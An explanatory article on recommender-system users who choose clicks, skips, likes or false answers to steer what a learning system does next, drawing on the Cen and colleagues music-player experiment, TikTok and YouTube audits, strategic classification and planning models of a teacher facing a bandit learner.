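# Users who choose feedback to steer a learning system, and how a system can interpret them

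## Feedback as a report and feedback as a lever

Recommender systems, adaptive questionnaires and many other programs learn what a person wants from that person's responses to what they show or ask. We call such a program a learner, and any response it updates on (a click, a skip, a rating, an answer, time spent) feedback. Designers usually treat feedback as a sincere report, so they take a click to mean that the person liked the item. But many people know, at least roughly, that their responses affect what the learner does next, and they can choose a response for that effect. Researchers draw on machine learning, economics and game theory to study how such people choose their responses, and how a learner can still work out what they want.

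A person scrolling through short videos comes to a good clip of a cat. Clicking on it is worth 1 to them, and skipping it is worth 0. They expect a click to fill the next ten slots with cat clips worth 0.3 each, and a skip to fill them with mixed items worth 0.6 each. A sincere user, who responds to each item on its own merits, compares 1 with 0 and clicks, for a total of 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4. A planning user, who chooses feedback partly for its effect on the learner's later behaviour, compares the totals and skips, for a total of 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6. The two users have the same tastes but send opposite signals, so a system that takes the skip at face value wrongly concludes that the planning user dislikes cats.

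*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes the cat-video case without numbers. Adding numbers shows how much the user's best choice depends on their horizon, the number of future steps they take into account. If a click is worth 1 + 0.3n to the user over n later items and a skip is worth 0.6n, a user who looks three items ahead should still click (1.9 against 1.8), but one who looks four or more ahead should skip.

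What the user does also depends on what they believe about the system. Cen and colleagues point out that a user who thinks the platform tracks only explicit reactions may watch the clip and withhold the "like". In the example above, if that belief is correct, the user gets both the clip and the mixed feed, for a total of 7. If the platform also counts watching time, the feed still fills with cats and the total is 4.

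### The loop and the exogeneity assumption

*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) breaks the interaction into three repeated steps. The learner picks a query, such as a video to show or a film to ask about, obtains a response, and refits its model with the new query-response pair added to its data. The refitted model determines the next query, so each response both provides evidence about the person and influences what the learner does next. Standard methods model only the evidence. They assume that the probabilities of a person's responses to an item are the same whenever it appears. The paper calls a person who fits this assumption a naive teacher.

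The underlying assumption is exogeneity, which *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) defines to mean that a user's reaction depends on the item and not on the algorithm that recommended it. If this holds, a skip on YouTube is evidence about the video, since the same person would have skipped it under any other recommender. The assumption is convenient for engineers because it lets them collect data under one algorithm and use them to train or assess another.

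Exogeneity is a weaker condition than it may sound. It allows people to be moody, careless or inconsistent, as long as that noise doesn't depend on the learner's rule. The planning user in the cat case is consistent but still violates it. If that user were told that the system ignores skips and clicks, they would click on the clip, even though their tastes hadn't changed.

### How users choose and learners infer

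A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of choices whose consequences unfold over time. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. Most work on learning systems treats the program as the decision-maker and the person as part of its environment. When a user plans their feedback to steer the system, the user is the decision-maker, their responses are the actions, and the learner's updating is the environment.

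A best response is the choice that does best against a given strategy of the other side. Against a recommender that chases clicks in the way described, skipping is the user's best response. (The term can confuse here. In their 2023 model, Cen and colleagues attach it to the sincere user, whose click is the best response to the item on the screen, with the recommender's rule left out of account.)

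Real people don't reliably pick the best option, and a model that says they do will break at the first slip. Researchers therefore often use the softmax choice rule, under which a person picks better options more often. If Q(a) is the total value that the person expects from action a, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

where β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes a certainty. The planning user in the cat case weighs 6 against 4, so at β = 0.5 they skip 73% of the time and at β = 1 they skip 88% of the time. The sincere user weighs only 0 against 1, and at β = 1 skips 27% of the time.

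The standard way for the learner to infer tastes from responses is Bayesian updating. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the user, multiplies it by the probability of the observed response under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose it starts with even odds that the cat clip is worth 1 or −1 to this user. If it assumes sincere users with β = 1, the probability of a skip is 27% if the clip is worth 1 and 73% if it is worth −1. After one skip, the learner's probability that the user likes the clip drops from 50% to 27%.

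A planning-aware learner interprets feedback on the assumption that the user may be planning. Suppose one receives the same skip, and its model treats it as certain that this user plans as in the cat case. Under that model, someone who likes the clip skips it 88% of the time, and someone who dislikes cats nearly always does. The learner's probability that the user likes the clip therefore falls only to about 47%. Both learners update by the same rule, and their results differ only because their models of the person differ. Inferring someone's aims by assuming that they planned their actions to serve those aims is called inverse planning.

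### Why people steer

People who plan their feedback can have different aims, and sometimes they want to help the learner. Peltola and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that tries out a row of options, where similar options give rewards at similar rates. Its first query lands on an option that rarely gives a reward. A naive teacher will very probably answer 0. The best answer for a planning teacher is 1, because it makes the learner more likely to look next near the option with the highest reward rate. This answer is misleading as a report on the item, but it serves the learner's goal of accumulating reward, which the teacher shares.

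Steering does not seem to require a conflict of interest. In the model that Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) present in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, the user and the recommender have identical payoffs, but users still depart from consuming what they like. The paper relates the problem to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person teaches a machine an aim that both then pursue.

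Other people steer to protect themselves from a learner whose objective differs from theirs. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) mentions a user who believes the recommender is promoting particular content regardless of the user's interests, and who acts to prevent it. Ride-hailing can involve the same conflict, with more money at stake. A platform may earn a fixed share of every fare a driver accepts, while the driver also cares how well the ride pays and whether it leads towards home. Cen and colleagues cite Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides they would normally accept, because they have learned that the algorithm doesn't penalise them for it.

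Some users also give feedback to influence what other people see. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records, so one user's click can change another user's feed. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. This small sample of self-reports is good evidence that the practice exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. Fedorova and colleagues also describe organised versions, such as readers on TikTok who agree to engage with books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fans do something similar when they repeatedly play a favourite musician's songs to raise the play count, or post glowing reviews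 to promote a product. Such feedback may have nothing to do with the user's own tastes or future feed.

A learner can't tell from feedback alone why a user gave it, but the motive affects how the learner should respond. Someone who "likes" a video that bored them might want more from its creator, want to crowd out something the platform keeps pushing, or want strangers to see it. Inferring the user's plan helps both sides when they share an aim, but otherwise it may reveal exactly what the user was trying to withhold, which gives the user a reason to change the plan.

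### The contrast with strategic classification

The best-known theory of people who adapt to a learning system is about people who change their features rather than their feedback. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. A school that used this number to select students would encourage parents to buy books and leave them unread. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects, and a second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes their features whenever doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance at a cost below 2.

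Suppose the school wants households that start with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.03. If the school sets the bar at 100, families that start with 34 to 99 books will buy their way in, since even 66 books cost only 1.98. If it sets the bar at 166, only families that started with at least 100 find the purchase worthwhile, so the rule again picks out the right households, though many of them have to buy useless books. The school can do this because it moves first and can't revise the rule afterwards. Game theorists call it commitment when one side fixes and reveals its strategy before the other side chooses, and they call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. This set-up is still standard. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which is about making the theory's account of behaviour more realistic, starts from the same game.

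This differs from the cat video in two ways. The first, which is not essential to the theory, is that Hardt's Contestant wants a favourable decision whether or not it is correct, whereas a user of a recommender mostly wants the system to predict their preferences correctly. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) extend the theory to users who want correct predictions, on the grounds that "not all strategic behavior is gaming". They note that a system with aligned users has reason to explain its model clearly, so that users can adapt to it well.

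The remaining difference is time. In strategic classification, a person alters their file, receives a decision, and is done. In the feedback loop, the altered response becomes training data, and what the system learns from it affects the same person later. Strategic classification also has repeated versions, but these can still be one-shot for each person. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the learner faces a long sequence of people and can change its classifier as they arrive. But each person responds to the classifier used in their own round, and their payoff depends only on that round, so nobody has a reason to give up a good outcome now to make the system better informed later. Cen and colleagues distinguish the two settings in the same way.

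### What counts as strategic

Researchers disagree about whether the cat-video user is "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues use the word only for actions that anticipate the actions or reactions of other agents. They discuss a listener who picks a track they don't much like because they expect the system to then offer better tracks by the same artist. If the listener believes that the recommender's policy is stationary, or that it serves the listener's interests, they are planning in an environment that the policy determines, and their behaviour "remains non-strategic". Both papers by Cen and co-authors apply the word to any user who adapts their behaviour to get better recommendations later.

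The difference between a report and a lever rests on an older distinction between acting on a passive world and acting on a world that tries to anticipate you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates this distinction with a traveller who must choose between three bridges: one is safe, one lies under falling rocks, and one has cobras. The traveller can study the rocks and the snakes, estimate the odds and choose. This no longer works if an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, because any good reason for picking a bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there.

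A recommender with a fixed update rule reacts to the user but doesn't reason about what the user is trying to do. Boutilier and colleagues are right to distinguish it from a system that reasons about the user, but designers can turn the first kind into the second. Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook noticing that people ration their "likes" and switching to the time they spend on each post, after which people learn to manage their scrolling too. Each side is then anticipating the other, so the user no longer has a fixed rule to plan against.

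The disagreement is about behaviour as well as words. Boutilier and colleagues predict that most users will simply select the option they prefer at the moment, and that strategic behaviour will be limited, if it exists at all. They give no data for this prediction, which appears in a paper about research challenges. It seems to underestimate how much users plan in general. Nearly 60% of the TikTok users surveyed by Haupt and colleagues said that they actively curate their feeds, and a music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour when they expected recommendations to follow. The prediction is much more plausible if it means only that few users reason all the way to an equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's.

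The wider usage is more useful for interpreting feedback, because the skipped cat video misleads a face-value learner just as badly when the recommender anticipates nothing. From here on, "planning user" therefore covers everyone whom Cen and co-authors would call strategic, including people who plan against a completely fixed rule. A separate term, "planning-aware", describes a learner that models the user.

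## Evidence that people adjust their feedback to steer

Platform logs are poor evidence of whether users plan their feedback, because they record a skip without the reason for it. Recommendations also respond to each click, so two people who behave differently soon see different items, and it is hard to tell whether later differences in their behavior come from the people or the items. To avoid these problems, researchers have run an experiment with a player that ignored its listeners' feedback, asked people what they do, and used fake accounts to see which kinds of feedback change a feed.

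### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online to use it for two five-minute sessions. They excluded 28 people who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average, leaving 657. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what the listener did. Only the instructions varied between participants.

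Half of the participants read that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people like in general, and expected no recommendations. Everyone then did a warm-up session, behaving as they would on Spotify or a similar service. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave a third group no such information. This made six combinations (a 3-by-2 design).

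None of these instructions should affect a sincere user. The promise of recommendations gives a planning user reason to think further ahead, and information about what the algorithm counts changes which responses best serve their goals.

Both kinds of instruction changed participants' behavior. Participants told that likes count gave an average of 2.9 more likes and dislikes than the group given no information, and those told that listening time counts gave 3.0 fewer. The "likes" group averaged 11.7 and the "listening time" group 6.4, although both heard random songs from the same pool. The promise of recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 fast skips (within five seconds of a song's start) and 6.9 clicks on the player's other controls, such as pausing or jumping ahead.

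Information about likes and the promise of recommendations affected different people, which the averages don't show. Information about likes changed whether people used the buttons at all. In the "likes" group, 4% gave at most one like or dislike, compared with 15% of the group without information and 23% of the "listening time" group. The promise of recommendations mostly made active people more active. It raised the share who gave more than 20 likes and dislikes from 6% to 17%, but barely changed the share who gave almost none.

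### Steering or obliging the experimenter

The obvious alternative explanation is experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Someone who hears that an algorithm uses likes may press the like button more because the researchers seem to want that.

Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects, in which participants behave as they think the researchers want, can't explain most of their results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so those who expected recommendations had little basis for guessing what behavior the researchers wanted. They still clicked more on controls that no instruction had mentioned. People who read the listening-time message used likes less, even though it didn't mention them. The promise of recommendations also affected age groups differently, adding 5.6 fast skips among participants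 under 35 but only 1.3 among older ones.

The argument about the promise is the best of these. The listening-time argument is weaker. Telling participants that the algorithm will pay more attention to listening time suggests that likes now matter less, and a participant who only wants to oblige the experimenter could infer that as easily as one who wants good recommendations. The age comparison doesn't show much, because older and younger people might also differ in how they oblige an experimenter.

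If people respond to information about the algorithm because they want better recommendations, the information should have more effect on those who expect recommendations than on those who have nothing to gain. The experiment found no sign of this. In the regression that controls for warm-up behaviour, the "likes" message multiplied the number of likes and dislikes by about 1.38. The estimated effect among people who expected recommendations was 0.95 times the effect among those who didn't, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.3. The study may have been too small to detect some extra effect among people who expected recommendations.

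Cen and colleagues call this surprising. They suggest that most people already believe likes matter more than listening time, and so press the buttons more whenever they have a reason to, whatever the message. That could explain why the promise raised likes in every group, but not why people who expected no recommendations responded to the messages. Habit might explain their response, since Cen and colleagues note that people who steer on their own platforms may keep doing so in a laboratory, even though it has no consequences there.

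The listening-time results are also weak evidence. Someone steering a system that counts listening time should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the rest quickly, which would spread out their listening times. The spread increased in the "listening time" group, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). Promising recommendations reduced the spread and cut the average time per song by roughly a quarter.

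This faster pace makes the 3.6 extra likes and dislikes harder to interpret. Every session lasted five minutes, so people who moved on sooner heard more songs and had more chances to press like or dislike. Per song, the estimated effect of the promise on likes and dislikes is only about as large as its standard error, while the effects of the two messages remain clear. Cen and colleagues say that the per-song results don't change their interpretation, but these results seem to weaken part of it. The promise made people go through songs faster, perhaps to give the algorithm more to learn from, but there is little sign that it made them rate a larger share of the songs they heard.

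The promise added 4.7 likes and dislikes among participants who used music services more than once a week, and 1.5 among the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference). This is the best evidence that people were acting for their own later benefit, because frequent listeners have more to gain from good recommendations.

The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their feedback to what they think a system counts, and weaker evidence that they do it to improve their own recommendations. Because the songs were random, it can't show whether steering would have improved the recommendations. Cen and colleagues left field experiments to future work, and nobody appears to have published a replication on a real platform.

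### Feedback as a message to the learner

People can adapt their feedback to a learner without wanting anything for themselves, as teachers do. Suppose someone is training a virtual dog to walk along a path to a door, and gives it +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. If the dog tries to maximize its total reward, it will step forward and back forever, because each round trip earns 0.5. If it instead treats each reward as a message about the step it just took ("yes, that way"), it will walk to the door.

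Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used this kind of difference to find out what people mean by a reward. In three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments to signal what the learner should do, even when doing so would lead a reward-maximising learner to go wrong.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had found something similar in *Teachable Robots*, where untrained people taught a simulated robot a new task by giving it rewards. The teachers used rewards both to judge what the robot had just done and to guide what it would do next, and they gave more positive than negative feedback. They also changed how they taught as they formed a view of how the robot learned.

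These findings make the missing interaction in the music experiment less puzzling. Participants who expected no recommendations still believed that an algorithm was learning from them, and they may have wanted it to learn correctly. Whether or not that explanation is right, taking feedback at face value is a problem for designers, because the number of likes people give depends on what they think the likes are used for.

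### What users say they do

The participants in the music experiment also answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47% as definite steering, 28% as no steering and 25% as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure because it has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question gave examples of steering.

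One participant reported hating a Blink-182 song that came up during the experiment but giving it a thumbs-up anyway to hear similar bands. A system that took the rating at face value would wrongly conclude that they liked the song, the opposite of its mistake in the cat-video case. Other participants said they open links in a private window, or keep several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link won't affect their recommendations.

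Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users about the same kind of behaviour, and nearly 60% said they curate their feeds. Many of these users described watching more of what they want to see, or using likes and follows. Sincere users often do these things too, so the share of people whose feedback would mislead a system that takes it at face value is lower than the share who curate. Some respondents did describe misleading feedback, including one who presses "like" on animal and comedy videos when their feed becomes too dark, to some extent regardless of whether they enjoy them.

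Haupt and colleagues asked what people would do differently in a private mode, where TikTok didn't record what they watched. The answers separate the two kinds of user better. About 30% would change what they watch. Ten respondents would watch things they don't want anyone to associate with them, nine would watch things they now avoid because they would clog their feeds, and nine would explore more. The last two groups (18 people) are the closest the survey comes to the cat-video case, since their answers suggest people currently pass up videos because of the recommendations that would follow. Another 14 would change nothing because they didn't want less personalised recommendations, which suggests they also had the learning system in mind.

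The survey by Haupt and colleagues shows that steering isn't confined to teenagers, but not how common it is on TikTok. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and analysed 100 complete responses out of 118. About half the respondents were between 40 and 69 and most of the others were in their thirties, so they were older than typical TikTok users. This could bias the result either way, since the music experiment found no consistent difference between older and younger participants. Even for a random sample of 100, the margin of error on 60% would be about 10 percentage points, and the error from who signs up for such surveys could easily be larger. The survey also asked "Which actions do you take to curate the content" in the feed, which assumes that respondents do curate it.

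Other samples give very different figures. Dong's (2025) master's dissertation, *The Bidirectional Domestication Game*, surveyed 280 users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle-sharing app, and found that 94% had tried in some way to influence their feeds. Dong recruited them through convenience and snowball sampling, and 79% used the app daily. Satisfied users were more likely than dissatisfied ones to use evasive tactics, the opposite of what Dong had expected. This fits the idea that people steer partly because they use a feed a lot and care about it, although a one-time survey can't show which causes which.

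Interviews give a better picture of what people are trying to communicate. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Xiaohongshu, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and similar apps. Engineers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching or skipping, which they assume people produce without thinking about the system. Li and colleagues add intentional implicit feedback, a category for ordinary actions that people take so that the system will infer something from them. Twenty interviewees ignored or swiped past posts for this reason, 19 ran searches to change their feeds, and 12 stopped using an app for a while or switched to another, compared with 21 who used the "Not interested" button.

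One man who already got badminton videos spent longer on snowboarding videos so that the app would pick up his new interest in snowboarding. His watching time understated how much he liked badminton. Another interviewee swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested", because she thought a post that many people marked might not reach those who needed it. Her swipe would look the same in a log as a bored person's.

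People chose different signals depending on what they wanted. When interviewees wanted more variety, they used intentional implicit feedback in 24 of 29 cases, and when they wanted to get rid of inappropriate content, they used explicit controls in 10 of 12. These counts reflect only what a small, mostly young group happened to mention, but they suggest that "Not interested" is easier to interpret than a skip, which might mean dislike or just a wish for something different.

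### Are users' theories of the algorithm right?

People choose their feedback based on how they believe the system works, and those beliefs may be wrong. Researchers call these informal beliefs folk theories. Dong found that people who felt they understood Xiaohongshu's algorithm reported more attempts to train it, but the survey measured how confident they were in their understanding, not whether it was accurate.

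Some folk theories are about which content goes together. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would watch to see fewer make-up videos, and most chose American football in one question and weightlifting in another. More than half explained their choices by what men and women traditionally watch. This is a reasonable guess about a system that uses collaborative filtering, but the researchers didn't check it against TikTok's behaviour. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees had a more exotic theory, and talked loudly about topics near the phone so that the app would overhear.

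Audits can test the more ordinary theories, such as the belief that skipping or pressing a button gets rid of a topic. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated phones, using accounts they controlled. They recorded the viewing history that one account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, so they could compare different kinds of feedback from accounts that started with the same history.

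In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them got feeds that were 30.5% cooking videos. Accounts that skipped them within two seconds got 16%, and accounts that marked them "Not interested" got 4.75%, which was not significantly different from accounts that had never shown an interest. In fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not interested" button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in ten, even though the accounts using the button watched each video before marking it. The two worked about equally well in the other five. So people who think swiping is enough are partly right, but the button usually works better.

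The effect often didn't last. After 200 videos, Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts start watching the topic again, while matching accounts kept signaling disinterest. They counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its match.

| Topic | Share of feed without any sign of interest | Share after initial watching | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
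|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Whether a relapse is a failure depends on what the user wants. Someone who has changed their mind about fitness videos and someone who is trying to stop watching betting videos give the system the same feedback, but the first wants the feed to adapt and the second wants the system to ignore a lapse.

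Evidence on how well YouTube's "Not interested" button works is mixed. In *Does This Button Work?*, Mozilla (2022) followed volunteers using their own accounts and found that the button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated agents that watched videos on an assigned topic, then repeatedly tried one way of removing that topic from their recommendations. The button worked best, cutting recommendations on the topic by 88% on average.

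Part of the gap probably arises because automated agents are more persistent than people. An agent applies one strategy repeatedly, and Kaplan and colleagues' accounts likewise rejected every video that their classifier recognised as on topic. Real people have several interests, react inconsistently and may give up after a few tries. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees used the button less after it seemed to work poorly, though she also suspected that the platform needed repeated signals before it would adjust. Kaplan and colleagues say of their own results that the button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint users.

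In a survey of 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. TikTok puts its version in the share menu or behind a long press. People who don't find these controls have to steer with skips and watch time, which are harder to interpret.

Users may also be relying on the wrong signal. Participants in the music experiment mostly pressed more buttons when they had a reason to steer, as if likes had the most influence. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that watching had the strongest effect on TikTok's recommendations, and that the effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. If so, withholding the "like" from the cat clip is probably not enough to steer TikTok's recommendations.

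This finding may not hold for long either. Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits, the main one more than three and a half years old, which had found that following an account had the most influence. Data they requested from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that the system may ignore likes and follows in some test set-ups. Following didn't seem to work on the website even for ordinary accounts. Changing only the measure of personalisation could also completely change the findings. A user's theory can therefore be right when they form it and wrong a few years later. The change is hard to notice because most users have only their own feed as evidence. Replicating the audits took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months.

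## How a user plans feedback against a learner they understand

Most people who steer a learning system have a rough and partly wrong idea of how it works. To work out the best possible feedback, researchers start with a user who knows exactly how the learner will react to every response. Peltola and colleagues model this user's task as a Markov decision process. They call the user a teacher because user and learner share a goal, but the same mathematics works for a user with any other goal.

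### The user's decision problem

The process is a tuple of five parts, $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$:

- $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of states. The state $h_t$ is the history of queries and responses so far, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_t$, and it ends with the query that the user now has to answer.
- $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of actions, which are the possible responses, such as "yes" and "no".
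- $\mathcal{T}$ contains the transition probabilities $p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, y_t)$. They follow from the learner's cycle of refitting and querying. Refitting always gives the same result for the same data, but the choice of query may be random.
- $\mathcal{R}$ contains the rewards $R_t(h_t)$, which measure how well the current state serves the user's goal.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 1, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

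A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each response in each state. Its value is the total reward the user can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(h_1) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R_t(h_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the user's horizon, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ averages over the randomness in the learner's queries and the user's choices. The user wants the policy with the highest value.

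The state has to include the history because the user's environment is a learner. The same "yes" can have a large effect on a learner with no data and almost none on one with a thousand responses. If the learner summarizes its data as a few estimated weights, the user can keep track of those weights and the current query instead of the full history.

The cat-video user almost fits this model, except that they enjoy the clip if they click on it, so skipping it means missing that enjoyment. In the model of Peltola and colleagues, rewards depend only on which queries come up, so a false answer doesn't by itself reduce the reward.

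### Ten arms and a misleading "yes"

A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial and error. The learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward that depends on the choice. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the learner has to balance trying arms it has little data on against returning to arms that have done well. Here the rewards are the user's answers, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

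Peltola and colleagues' learner describes each arm k by a list of features $x_k$. It assumes the arm gives a payoff with probability $\sigma(x_k^{\mathrm{T}}\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a list of weights it learns and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. All arms share the same weights, so an answer about one arm also changes the learner's estimates for the others.

The learner picks its queries by Thompson sampling. It draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs, then queries the arm that would be best if those weights were right. If it gives an arm a 30% chance of being the best, it therefore queries that arm 30% of the time.

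The earlier example of a false answer that helps the learner uses this set-up. Its ten arms are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1, and the true payoff probabilities peak at about 0.6 near arm 3 and about 0.9 near arm 8. Before it has any data, the learner asks about arm 6, which lies between the peaks and pays off with probability 0.06. The best answer for a user who looks one step ahead is still "yes".

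This follows from each arm's three features: a constant, its closeness to 0.2 and its closeness to 0.8. Arm 6 is at about 0.56, so it is closer to 0.8, and a "yes" raises the learner's weight on closeness to 0.8 more than its weight on closeness to 0.2. The weight on the constant also rises, but this lifts every arm equally and doesn't change which one looks best. After a "yes", the next query is therefore more likely to land near arm 8. A "no" makes the right-hand side look worse, so the learner queries elsewhere.

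For a user who looks one step ahead, the value of answering y is

$$Q(h_t, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(h_t, y)\; x_k^{\mathrm{T}}\theta^*$$

where $p_k(h_t, y)$ is the probability that the learner queries arm k next and $\theta^*$ is the list of true weights, which the user knows. The user compares the average quality of the next query after "yes" with its average quality after "no". The learner has already asked about arm 6 and no answer can change that, so its payoff doesn't enter the comparison at all.

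### Why honest answers can be too slow

The user in this example knows where both peaks are, but the learner has asked about a different place, so an honest "no" is nearly useless. In most research on machine teaching, the teacher can avoid this problem by choosing the examples. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measure how much this helps. A learner that chooses its own yes-or-no questions can expect at most one bit of information from each honest answer, which is enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher who knows the target can choose a comparison that rules out more than half. A user who can only answer questions can't do this, but they can use a false answer to get a better question next time.

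False answers can also remove noise. Suppose one arm pays off 60% of the time and another 40%, and the learner treats them as unrelated. If the learner queries each arm once and the answers follow the true rates, they favour the better arm with probability 0.36, favour the worse one with probability 0.16, and otherwise tie. The user's best plan is to always answer "yes" for the better arm and "no" for the worse one, so that the answers favour the better arm every time.

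Given enough questions, honest answers would also teach the learner which arm is better, as well as the true rates. The planned answers would eventually lead the learner to estimate that one arm always pays off and the other never does. So honest answers are suboptimal mainly when few questions are left and the user cares about what the learner does next. A user who wanted the learner to predict payoffs accurately would have a different reward function and plan different answers.

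### Switching labels to get better questions

Peltola and colleagues show that a false answer can help even when the goal is an accurate model. Their learner sorts points into two classes using logistic regression, which here amounts to drawing a straight boundary between them. It starts with one labelled point from each class and can query the labels of ten more from a pool of 60. Each time, it queries the point whose predicted class is least certain, a rule known as uncertainty sampling.

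The researchers arranged the points in a pattern on which this rule does badly. The learner uses its ten questions on points that reveal little about the rest of the pool, so it learns a poor boundary. A planning teacher gives the wrong label for a few points. This shifts the boundary during learning, so the learner asks about more representative points, and its final classifier is more accurate on average.

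The teacher can't take back a false label, because the label stays in the training data and the learner can't ask about the same point twice. A false label therefore helps only if the later questions it leads to improve the fit more than the label itself damages it. Unlike the bandit user, who collects a reward at every step, this teacher is rewarded only at the end, for accuracy on the whole pool, so the teacher has to plan all ten answers together.

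This shows what is possible more than how people behave. The teacher knows the correct label of every point and can predict every question, and the data were chosen to make the learner's query rule fail. A person labelling photographs is unlikely to know which wrong label would lead to a better question seven steps later.

### The cost of looking ahead

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of arms and the horizon. If the learner could ask about any of K arms at each of T future steps, there are $K^T$ possible sequences of queries for each initial answer. With 100 arms and a horizon of four steps, that is 100 million sequences, not counting the different answers the user could give along the way.

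Peltola and colleagues use a shortcut called virtual arms. They average the features of the arms the learner might query next, weighted by the probability of each query, and continue as if the learner had asked about this average, rather than following each arm separately. The plan then branches only on the user's later answers, which leaves $2^{T-1}$ sequences for each initial answer, or eight for a horizon of $T = 4$ steps.

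The shortcut is exact if the learner's query rule involves no randomness, but otherwise it can mislead. If the next query is equally likely to be a horror film or a children's cartoon, the virtual arm is a nonexistent film halfway between the two. The user might want to say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, but the shortcut only lets them plan a single answer to the mixture. Peltola and colleagues mostly use a one-step horizon, partly for computational reasons and partly because they don't expect people to predict an interactive system far ahead.

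Researchers have also proved that no shortcut can work well in general. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) studies a repeated game between an "optimizer", who has the user's role, and a learner that follows a rule called multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a running total of what each of its options would have earned and chooses among them with the softmax rule, using these totals as the values. The optimizer knows the game and the rule exactly. Even so, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a small fixed loss per round of the best one, unless P = NP (roughly, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

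*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to many other learning rules, and to optimizers that may randomise. In the paper's hard games, the optimizer must spend rounds making an option attractive to the learner before it can collect a reward from that option. Some options interfere with each other, so a good plan requires finding a large set of compatible ones, which is a classic hard problem. Planning is easy in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an optimizer can do nearly as well as the best long-term plan by playing a best response to the learner's current behaviour each round.

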